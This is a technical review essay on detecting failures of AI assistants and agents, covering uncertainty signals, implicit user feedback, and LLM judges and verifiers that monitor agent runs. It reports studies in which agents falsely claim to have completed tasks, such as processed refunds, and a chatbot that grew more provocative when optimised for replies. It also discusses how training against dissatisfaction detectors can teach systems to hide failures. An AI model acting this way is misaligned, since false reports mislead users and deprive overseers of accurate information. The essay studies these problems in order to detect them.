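It is also unclear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. They still couldn't tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts when given a separate option for each. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found some introspection in open models even after several controls, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

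Sensitivity to anything unusual could still be useful in a failure detector. But in these experiments, researchers planted what the models were supposed to detect, and an ordinary mistake may not look unusual inside the model.

### Guessing and uncertainty

Leading models often answer questions when they would do better to decline. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model fails to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 200 of those, its rate is 50%, although only 20% of all its responses are wrong.

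In September 2026, the rate at maximum effort was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon is the stronger of the two Google models but guesses more often than Argon.

A model with a high rate may still have had an internal sign of uncertainty. Whether a model answers depends on how uncertain it is and on how much certainty it requires before answering, and training or instructions can change that requirement without changing the uncertainty. If two models each give their best answer a 30% chance of being right, one that answers anything above 20% will guess, and one that answers only above 60% will decline. OpenAI's figures fit this account, because GPT-6 Astra guessed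 much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that internal confidence signals drive a model's decision to decline. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes 2023 work by Slobodkin and colleagues, which found signs that models register a question as unanswerable even while inventing an answer to it.

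So a service whose model often guesses may gain the most from semantic entropy or a probe. But it can't assume that wrong answers will show signs of uncertainty. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, cites findings that models also make false statements with high certainty, across different models and tasks. The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish these confident errors from wrong guesses.

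### Certain and wrong

If all five answers to the question about gun murders had been "Baltimore", the semantic entropy would have been 0, and the token probabilities for the name would probably have been high. Yet the assistant's later figures in the original conversation put Chicago well ahead. A model that has learned something false will repeat it consistently, so agreement between answers doesn't show that they are correct.

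A model can also be certain and correct but still fail the user. If it tells the traveller who wanted to avoid crowds in Lisbon to go in May for the weather, it might recommend May in five more answers too. If May does have the best weather, there is no false statement to detect and no reason for the model to be uncertain, because its mistake was to answer a question about weather instead of crowds. The same is true for the airline agent when the system acknowledges a change and then loses it.

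Probes are a partial exception because they don't have to measure uncertainty. A probe trained on data that include many confident mistakes may learn to recognise similar ones. For the Lisbon question, someone would first have to find out what such users wanted and label the answers as failures.

### Access to each signal

| Signal | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind one answer | The developer, anyone who runs an open model, and customers whose provider returns the probabilities |
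| Answer consistency | Several answers to the same question, and a way to compare their meaning | Anyone who can send the question again |
| Activation probe | Activations from the running model, and past runs with known outcomes | The developer and anyone who runs an open model |

An airline that rents a closed model may therefore be able to check only the consistency between repeated answers. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which a separate open model reads the closed model's answer and supplies the token probabilities. These measure how unlikely the answer is under the second model, which may have different knowledge or a different style.

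A company that runs its own open model can use all three. vLLM, a widely used program for running them, can export activations from chosen layers, and Naagarajan and Streif's detector takes about a millisecond to score a run. Collecting trustworthy examples takes more work, though the detector stayed stable with as few as five successful runs and remained useful when about 30% of its supposedly successful examples were unlabelled failures. But the reference built from those runs doesn't fully transfer to another kind of task or to a new model, so the airline would have to collect successful runs again each time it replaced its agent's model.

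## Reading failure from the user's behaviour

A traveller who wants to avoid crowds in Lisbon but gets advice about the weather may reply, "I meant when it's quiet". That reply shows both the mistake and what the traveller wanted, and even a service that rents a closed model can read such messages. Implicit feedback of this kind is hard to interpret because people do most of the same things when nothing has gone wrong.

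| What the user does | Possible failure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The assistant misread the first version | The user has thought of a better question |
| Corrects the assistant | It got a fact or an instruction wrong | The user is adding a detail they had left out |
| Repeats the request | The answer didn't do what they asked | They want more of the same, or a second version to choose from |
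| Interrupts | The agent is doing the wrong thing | They have already heard what they needed |
| Undoes or rewrites the output | The work was unusable | They changed their mind, or prefer their own style |
| Changes tone | The answer annoyed them | They are in a hurry, or annoyed about something else |
| Leaves | They have given up | They have what they came for |

The preceding exchange often shows which explanation is right. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, classifies a message as pushback if the person rejects the agent's work, stops it partway, corrects it, or changes direction because of what it did. A message isn't pushback if the person gives the next step, answers the agent's question, asks for an explanation, or adds something the agent couldn't have known. The language model that applies these rules has to compare the message with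 what the agent had just done, not go by tone alone. For example, "Use the blue logo" is a correction if the user had already asked for blue, but new information if they hadn't.

Even genuine pushback doesn't mean that the task failed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted or pushed back in about half of all turns. Yet when a language model rated the success of every session from 0 to 100, 87.5% scored at least 50. Developers correct these agents as they go, so a correction often means that one step was faulty in a task that ends well.

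People who leave are harder to study, because their sessions may never reach the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

What users do with the output is also ambiguous. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the saved code, users kept 65.0% of its work. That could mean that the code was better or that the users checked it less. A security scanner found that these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as sessions in which people wrote all the saved code, so keeping the output is weak evidence that it was good.

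### From signals to a detector

Amazon was already using such signals on a large scale before today's chat assistants existed. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, describe how its voice assistant, Alexa, could learn from requests it had misunderstood, without anyone labelling them. The method has four steps:

1. One program marks each request as defective or not. It can use the user's behaviour, such as stopping the response, talking over it or saying "no, I said...". It can also use the system's, such as an "I don't know that one" or low confidence in what it heard.
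2. Another program finds requests that rephrase an earlier one in the same session.
3. A model learns to predict the defects from the information that Alexa uses to interpret requests, and keeps only those it predicts confidently. This removes many one-off problems and problems that a better interpretation couldn't fix.
4. If a rephrased request succeeded, the system treats its interpretation as the right one for the failed version too. A further model learns from more than eight million such pairs, and then proposes interpretations for failed requests that nobody rephrased.

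One user asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replied that there weren't any missions near Long Beach, California. The user then asked about the weather in San Diego and got a proper answer. The updated system recognised that the original question was about the weather.

The programs in the first two steps each had an F1 score above 0.70. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

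A detector with 70% precision and 70% recall scores 0.70. It misses three defects in ten, and three in ten of its alarms are false.

Knowing that a user is unhappy doesn't reveal the cause. When annotators examined a sample of the defects, they attributed 30% to misheard speech, 14% to a misinterpreted request and 25% to a poor response to a request that Alexa had understood. They couldn't determine the cause of the other 31%. The third step raised the share of misinterpretations to 39%, which made the remaining defects much more useful for improving how Alexa interprets requests.

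Annotators also compared the old and new systems on 2,000 requests that the two interpreted differently. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and in most of the others the two were equally good or equally bad. In a live trial, the share of defects among the changed requests fell from 72.9% to 42.2%, but this was measured by the same defect detector that had guided the changes, so the annotators' comparison is better evidence.

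Alexa's users gave short commands and could retry within seconds. For longer work by agents, a language model can read the whole exchange. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), a system developed at Amazon, gives a model the trajectory and a list of signals that includes thumbs-down ratings, abandonment, repetition and negative language. If the model finds dissatisfaction, a second model turns the user's correction into a statement of the form "expected X but got Y", then works backwards through the trajectory to find the earliest step that conflicts with what the user expected.

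The second model identified the right step in 72.7% of 60 invented cases of dissatisfaction. The full test set had only 15 cases without a failure, too few to reliably estimate how many false alarms the system would raise in a live service, where most runs presumably succeed.

### Feedback in chat conversations

Even people find it hard to agree on what counts as feedback in open-ended chat. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous models, and 34 came from WildChat. They looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing one out and correcting it, and asking for something the answer lacked.

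Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the user messages in later turns, and little of it was positive. Sharma and colleagues cite a count in which just under 4% of ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. Some of the difference comes from the definition, since Liu and colleagues include mild requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" More of it comes from the sample. Their LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in each of them, whereas many ordinary conversations end before the user writes a second message.

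Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the kind of feedback, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, found 36% of the messages labelled as feedback (recall), and 61% of the messages it flagged had that label (precision). A current model would probably do better than this small one from 2024, but no detector can agree with the labels much more closely than people agree with each other.

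A user's feedback doesn't establish whether the answer was good or bad. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found people praising the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Negative feedback can also be a new request. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once using the feedback and once from the original request alone. For the LMSYS conversations, a scoring model then chose between the two rewrites. It chose the version that used the feedback 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% when it was given the feedback too. Using the feedback often made the answer score worse against the original request, which suggests that users were often asking for something they hadn't mentioned before. The person who wanted a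 label on the y-axis might have expected one from the start or thought of it on seeing the plot.

Liu and colleagues suspect that training on the feedback had mixed results for the same reason. They trained two small models on the rewritten answers and compared them with models trained on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. Using the feedback improved results in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worsened them in all four on a test of longer, more detailed requests. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

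### Checking the signals against users' own reports

Outside annotators may misjudge whether a user was unhappy. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. In the 107 English conversations, 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed a marked response. The researchers tested whether a detector could identify those messages.

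They measured success by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve shows the detector's precision at each level of recall as one lowers the score threshold for flagging a message. The area is roughly the average precision across those levels. Suppose a detector ranks five messages by score, and the two dissatisfied ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first dissatisfied message and 2/4 at the second dissatisfied message, so the average is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, here 17.8%.

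The table shows the AUPRC for three of the methods, in percent, according to what the detector could read.

| Method | Only the assistant's answer | Only the user's next message | The user's next and previous messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small language model trained on labelled examples | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, given instructions but no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 23.7 |
| An outlier detector using OpenAI's text embeddings | 26.2 | 20.0 | 32.8 |

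The best result is about 15 points above chance. At that level, roughly one flag in three is right on average, so a reviewer would spend most of their time on satisfied users. BERT-small did almost as well when given only the assistant's answer as when given the user's reaction to it, so it may have learned which answers tend to disappoint people. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on conversations with new users.

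The outlier detector gained most when it was also given the user's previous message. It converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measures how isolated that embedding is from its neighbours. In one conversation, a user asked for Instagram profile text for a shop that sells Apple Watches, then replied "SHORTER". That reply is easier to interpret alongside the request.

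Saito and colleagues found that the dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect in this way averaged 10 words, while those that were easy to detect anyway averaged 28. The first group also differed more in style from the user's previous message. This makes sense, because whether a one-word reply is a sign of annoyance may depend on whether the user usually writes full sentences.

Comparing the style of a user's messages can't detect dissatisfaction that the user expresses by repeating themselves. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got them, and then asked for "5 more". The user had marked the ten uses as dissatisfying, but the two messages are nearly identical, and most readers would take the second as a sign of interest.

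The gain from the previous message didn't appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. This may reflect differences in how people complain, but the samples contained only 20, 6 and 26 conversations. One Japanese user asked about a television series, and the assistant looked for planned repeats. The user replied that they meant the one currently on air, but didn't mark the answer as dissatisfying. Flagging that reply would be a false alarm in a study of dissatisfaction, but it would correctly detect a failure, because the assistant had misread the request.

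### Voice and face

Many voice assistants convert speech to text before a language model sees it, so the model can't detect an irritated tone. Newer models take the sound directly, but Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) found in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* that these models make little use of the user's tone.

Luo and colleagues recorded 353 tasks in four versions each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the content and judge the tone. The models labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated when only the wording was frustrated, but at most 3.1% when only the voice was, so they were judging mostly by the words. Seven of the models did recognise strong anger performed by actors, in 73% to 100% of clips.

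In two open models, the researchers could look for the missing information directly. Probes on the part of the model that processes sound picked the more frustrated of two clips 67% and 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At the point where the model answers, the probes' accuracy had dropped to 61% and 54%. A company that runs its own voice model might therefore learn more about the user's mood from a probe on the early layers than from asking the model.

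People weren't very accurate either. Ten listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. If 100 of 1,000 customers sounded this frustrated, listeners with the same accuracy would flag 56 of them and 225 of the others, so only about 20% of their flags would be correct. Real customers may be easier to judge than a synthetic voice, particularly for someone who heard how the same person sounded a minute earlier.

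Robots can also watch the user's face. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) invited teams to detect errors in 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The data described facial movements, head position and speech. Annotators marked 414 errors in which the system departed from its design, for instance by interrupting the user or not responding. They also marked 224 occasions when the user interrupted to correct it, which the researchers treat as errors from the user's point of view.

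The organisers' own detector examined three seconds at a time. In 20 test sessions, it caught 39.5% of the system's errors and raised 163 false alarms, about eight per session. It caught 29.0% of the users' corrections and raised 97 false alarms. The published F1 scores imply that about 17% of the alarms for system errors were correct, as were about 8% of those for user corrections. Two teams later beat these results.

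The next round of the competition used only faces. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) provided webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers' detector used the viewer's face to predict whether the video contained a failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on ordinary videos, was 50.4%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

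In a second task, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome, and a detector predicted from their faces whether they expected things to go badly. Such a detector could in principle warn a robot before it makes a mistake, but the AUROC was only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Each of the three teams that submitted valid models beat the organisers' results in at least one task. The viewers had nothing at stake, so people who would be affected by a robot's mistake may be easier to read.

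### Failures that cause no reaction

Users can't react to failures they haven't noticed, so better cameras or language models alone won't solve the problem. If users notice half of a service's failures and a detector recognises 70% of their reactions, the detector catches 35% of the failures. The share is lower where most failures are invisible, as in Potts and Sudhof's transcripts.

Users who notice a failure don't always react to it, either. Cao and colleagues report that users did not react to every robot error, although a robot that interrupts or ignores you is hard to overlook.

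The user may also share the system's mistaken belief. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a robot to put out an electrical fire with water. The person's face and voice will show no objection as the robot fetches the water, because it is doing what they asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their robot work out what an instruction assumes about the world and check those assumptions before it acts.

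### Learning to please instead of to succeed

A detector of user dissatisfaction can also become a training target, and the system may then learn to prevent signs of dissatisfaction without preventing the failure. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) provide early evidence of how much the choice of signal matters in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained models to predict how a user will react, using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot. BlenderBot then generated 20 possible replies at each turn, and the prediction determined which one it sent.

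When the researchers chose the replies most likely to get any response, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. They suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. Choosing replies that would make the user respond with joy reduced controversial replies to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%. People who compared the replies also preferred the replies chosen for joy to the original chatbot's.

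Joy therefore looks like the better target, but this was social conversation, where much of the aim is to be pleasant. Nobody measured whether the user had learned anything true or finished a task. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice. The conflict between pleasing users and telling them the truth is sharper in customer service, where "Your refund is on its way" will please a customer more than "I couldn't process your refund", even when it is false. The experiment by Naveed and Fain, in which people found the most accurate assistant the least satisfying, suggests that the risk is real.

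Training against a detector also makes its readings harder to interpret. If the number of annoyed customers halves afterwards, the system may be failing less often, or it may have become better at keeping people happy despite its failures. The airline can tell which happened by checking a sample of bookings in its database, as long as it hasn't used those bookings to train the system.

### Asking users and watching them

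A service could ask the user directly, which avoids interpreting a change in tone. But Liu and colleagues point out that such questions can be disruptive, and Park and colleagues say they add friction. Pang and colleagues add that users may not want the burden of answering, or may give unreliable answers.

"Was this helpful?" also can't reveal a failure that the user hasn't noticed. A question that shows what the agent did has a better chance of revealing it, such as "I've moved you to the 11 pm flight. Is that the one you wanted?" In the PersonaCUABench experiments, when simulated users could see what had changed, they were about half as likely to believe a failed task was done. The agent has to take the flight time from the stored booking, though, because a question based on its own mistaken account would repeat the error. Users would soon tire of being asked after every small step, so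 a service might save such questions for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

Watching users takes none of their time, but it reduces their privacy. Saito and colleagues warn that the Japanese conversations they collected may reveal political preferences or social values. They asked the participants for consent and paid them. Baumann and colleagues used sessions that developers had chosen to make public, and still ran software to remove names, email addresses and passwords. Park and colleagues argue that their method raises few privacy concerns because no human annotator has to read the requests. That protects users from employees reading their requests, but the company still analyses what they say.

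Video is more intrusive, and withholding it to protect privacy limits what a detector can learn. Cao and colleagues kept the recordings private and released only 581 measurements derived from them, such as the intensity of particular facial movements. A year later, Parreira and colleagues released the face recordings themselves so that teams could train models on the images, but made each team sign an agreement not to share the recordings or use them for anything else.

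A deployed robot would also have to watch people while nothing was wrong. In Cao and colleagues' training data, users were correcting the system in only about 3% of the three-second windows. Comparing people with their own past behaviour, which helped with English text, means storing some of that behaviour. An airline that can look up the refund in its own database would struggle to justify a lasting record of how each customer looks and sounds when annoyed, which is a large intrusion compared with keeping one previous message.

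## Monitoring an agent's run with a separate detector

The trajectory of a run often contains evidence that the agent overlooked and the customer never saw. A separate program can read the trajectory, during the run or afterwards, and estimate whether the agent failed. There are three main designs. An LLM judge reads the trajectory and gives a verdict. A small classifier learns from past runs which words or tool calls tend to accompany failure. Structural rules look for specific patterns, such as a loop, a missing write call (one that changes a record) or a run that stops too early.

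The table shows what each design can detect in the simpler and harder versions of the missing refund.

| Design | What the airline has to supply | Refund never requested | Refund requested, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | The trajectory, and preferably the airline's rules | Detectable by comparing the closing message with the calls | Detectable only if the judge can query the database |
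| Trained classifier | Past runs with known outcomes | Detectable if similar runs have failed before | Not detectable from a normal-looking run |
| Structural rules | A list of the calls that each kind of task needs | Detectable, because the refund call is missing | Not detectable, because the call is present |

### How often agents falsely claim success

The most detailed figures on false success come from Advani, who analysed 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind the airline example. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". About 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% ended with the agent either handing the customer over or saying that it hadn't finished, and the other 20% were ambiguous. A person who labelled 200 of the failures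 agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of them.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, or about one in ten of all runs. In the telecoms domain they made up only 3% of failures (15 cases in 4,050 runs). A plausible explanation is that the simulated telecoms customer could check the state independently, so an agent that wrongly announced a repair would presumably find out before the conversation ended. But this was the only such domain, and it may differ from the other two in other ways.

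The share of failures that were false successes also differed widely between models, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani found the same problem among coding agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent reported success. The share was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

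The 76% isn't comparable with the customer-service figures. The AppWorld runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out runs that ended without a status. The analysis also covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail". A service that relies on a status field should first check whether its agent ever reports anything other than success.

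### Confident endings and LLM judges

Advani then asked each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) to judge 295 of the customer-service runs under five conditions. In three of them, the model saw the whole run, the run without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool results. In the other two, it saw the whole run and was told either to use a checklist or to review the run turn by turn.

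Across all combinations of model and prompt, the highest AUROC for telling false successes from true ones was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging runs without the closing message. Advani also gave some of the judges the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions. This raised Sonnet's AUROC on whole runs only from 0.576 to 0.632.

Comparing false successes with honest failures gives the clearest sign that confident wording misled the judges. Both kinds of run had failed, so an accurate judge would score them about equally and the AUROC would be near 0.5, but it was between 0.18 and 0.30. The judges tended to rate a run that ended with "I'm transferring you to a human" as more likely to have failed than one that ended with a false "Your refund has been processed". For three judges that Advani examined more closely, the average scores for the two kinds of run differed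 by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without the closing message, the judges' AUROCs were still only 0.52 to 0.64, so wording can't be the whole explanation. To judge such a run, a model has to work out which fare, refund or order change the rules require, which may be about as hard as the agent's original task.

Advani also reports that judges did no better than 0.54 on AppWorld, but this result adds little. The test contained only failed runs, half of them falsely reported as successes. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5.

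### Counting words and calls

Advani's classifiers are much simpler than the judges. For each run, a program counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to those that appear in few other runs. A statistical model then learns from labelled runs how much each word or pair raises or lowers the probability of a false success. When no task appeared in both the training and the test data, two versions of this method had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. A neural language model with 184 million parameters, trained on the same runs, also reached 0.83. One of the simple classifiers took about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a call to a judge took about four seconds.

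Advani's comparison of the best judge with the classifier is unfair to the judge. Advani reports that when each flags a tenth of its test runs, the judge catches only 13% of false successes and the classifier catches 72%. But the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs and only 7% of the classifier's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore catch only about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag were right. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier's was 0.834 on the judges' test runs.

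A more basic worry is that the labels and the classifier both use the closing message. Advani labelled a failed run a false success if its ending contained certain phrases, so a classifier might score well just by rediscovering those phrases. Advani tested for this circularity in three ways:

- Removing the 30 most informative words and word pairs lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939. (These figures are higher than 0.83 because the same tasks could appear in training and testing.)
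- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- In AppWorld, the labels came from the status field and the state of the apps, and the classifier read only the sequence of calls. Its AUROC was 0.95.

The first two tests are reassuring. The third shows that false success follows a pattern in agents' actions as well as their writing. Agents that falsely reported success had often read records, such as a list of payments, repeatedly and then finished without changing anything. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried the same order several times.

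But the AppWorld classifier's 0.95 is little evidence of how well a service could find false successes, because the classifier separated them from honest failures, which the status field already does. The service needs to separate false successes from true ones, and the AppWorld data contained no true successes.

The customer-service classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simpler version's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83 but made the more complex version worse. Changing the model mattered less. When Advani left all runs from one model family out of the training data, the average AUROC on that family was about 0.91, again with tasks shared between training and testing. A classifier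 trained on runs from 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs from the newer ones.

### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's test are no longer leading models, and newer ones have done much better on other data. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares judges on runs by web-browsing agents. Kev-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, had an AUROC of 0.887, GPT-5.6 with reasoning about 0.92, and Anthropic's Opus about 0.93.

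It is unclear how much of the difference from Advani's 0.64 comes from better models. Advani tested only failures that ended with a claim of success, whereas a general collection of failed web runs also includes agents that visibly got stuck, which are easy to detect. In the same comparison, the judges identified looping with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but the large language models scored only 27% to 34% on unwanted side effects. The judges were weakest on the failures a service most needs them to catch, because a customer is more likely to miss a side effect than a loop.

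Two examples in *GAUGE* (2026) suggest that newer judges miss some false successes and catch others. In one, a retail customer wanted to change every pending T-shirt order to the same colour, size and style. The agent said it had done this but had missed one order. An LLM judge gave the run 7 out of 7, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. In the other, an airline customer left happy after a rebooking that didn't match the request, and GPT-5.4 gave the run 1 out of 7.

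The judge can also detect problems that a person misses. *GAUGE* describes a mathematics tutor that showed working with 30 passes for each of 11 players, which makes 330, but gave the answer as 165. The student rated the session 10 out of 10, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 1 out of 7.

Judges' errors depend on which tasks the agent fails. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 14 LLM judges of web agents. On average, the judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. They also tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failures, although with only four agents this could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, a judge may become less accurate when a service upgrades its agent.

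Screenshots cause other mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge for each of six sets of phone tasks assessed about 88% to 99% of runs correctly. Judges sometimes marked a successful run as failed because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot, or because the agent had changed a setting or deleted an item without any visible effect.

### Judges that can look for themselves

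A judge that can open files and query databases can check the outcome directly instead of inferring it from the trajectory. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by running the same models as judges with and without tools. Their benchmark, *AJ-Bench*, has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For all but the research tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the result.

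Giving the judge access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The gains were largest for slide presentations, at 31 and 25 percentage points, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6. Letting the judge take more steps improved its scores, but letting it reason for longer did not consistently help. DeepSeek with tools also beat the best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro (75.1%). Tool access can therefore make up for a weaker model, though both judges still made many mistakes with tools.

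The design by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, goes further in automating the read-back check described earlier. The verifier starts after the agent has finished and works in four steps:

1. It explores the apps, folders and databases to learn where evidence might be.
2. It turns the user's request into a list of requirements.
3. It checks each requirement by reading files, querying databases or looking at the screen, and chooses the next check according to what is still unresolved.
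4. Fixed rules combine the findings into success, failure or no verdict.

Under the rules, the verifier can use an agent's confident claim that it has finished to decide where to look, but that claim alone doesn't show that a requirement was met. The verifier counts a requirement as met only if it finds evidence in stored data, and as unmet only if two separate checks show that the requirement wasn't met.

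Sun and colleagues compared this verifier with a judge given only the trajectory. The verifier, the judge and the agents they assessed all used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Environment | Failed runs accepted by the judge | Failed runs accepted by the verifier | Runs on which the verifier gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop computer) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
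| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

When an agent falsely reported that it had finished, the verifier rejected the report about 80% of the time. Some of the improvement comes from runs where the verifier gave no verdict, since those don't count as accepted. For the same reason, the verifier failed to confirm 12% to 40% of successful runs, depending on the environment. A service would need a way to handle these unconfirmed runs, or it would wrongly conclude that it had failed many satisfied customers.

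Evidence mattered more than model strength. On a set of difficult recorded runs, replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the verifier's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and changed the accuracy of two judges that worked from the trajectory by −0.7 and +0.4 points. The verifier still reached only 73.1% accuracy on those runs, where it could search the recording but not the live system.

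The verifier had broad access in these tests. On the simulated phone, it could read every file and database that the benchmark's own checker could. An airline can give a verifier similar access to its bookings, but not to the bank that receives the refund. The verifier also has to read the system without changing it. Sun and colleagues allowed only a fixed set of read commands and compared the relevant data before and after. A separate project with the same name, *VeriCUA* (2026), sends a second model into the live environment to look for missing evidence and tells it not to complete or repair the task. Each inspection starts from the state the last one left, so a careless click could affect the verdict.

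### What a step count can do

Before adopting any of these detectors, a service should test how well a trivial one works. Naagarajan and Streif compared their activation-based detector with trivial ones on the same runs. None of the methods below was trained on labelled failures.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 |
| Comparing the text with that of successful runs | 0.551 |
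| Looking for phrases that suggest giving up* | 0.594 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Detecting repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of activations from those of successful runs | 0.787 |

\* Measured on a smaller set of runs.

Counting steps worked better than the loop detector, the text comparison or the judge, which labeled 99% of runs as failures. The loop detector had little to find because most of these agents failed by giving up, which an agent can do without repeating anything.

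Run length isn't a reliable sign of failure. Failed airline runs tended to have longer transcripts than successful ones (AUROC 0.740), but failed retail runs tended to have slightly shorter ones (0.456), so flagging long runs would do slightly worse than chance in retail. Some of the activation detector's advantage also came from length, since its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after the researchers removed the effect of transcript length.

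On the easiest tasks in Advani's AppWorld runs, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37, so call count alone would probably separate many of them. This is a reason for caution about other detectors, and a complex one is best judged by how much it improves on such a baseline in the same domain.

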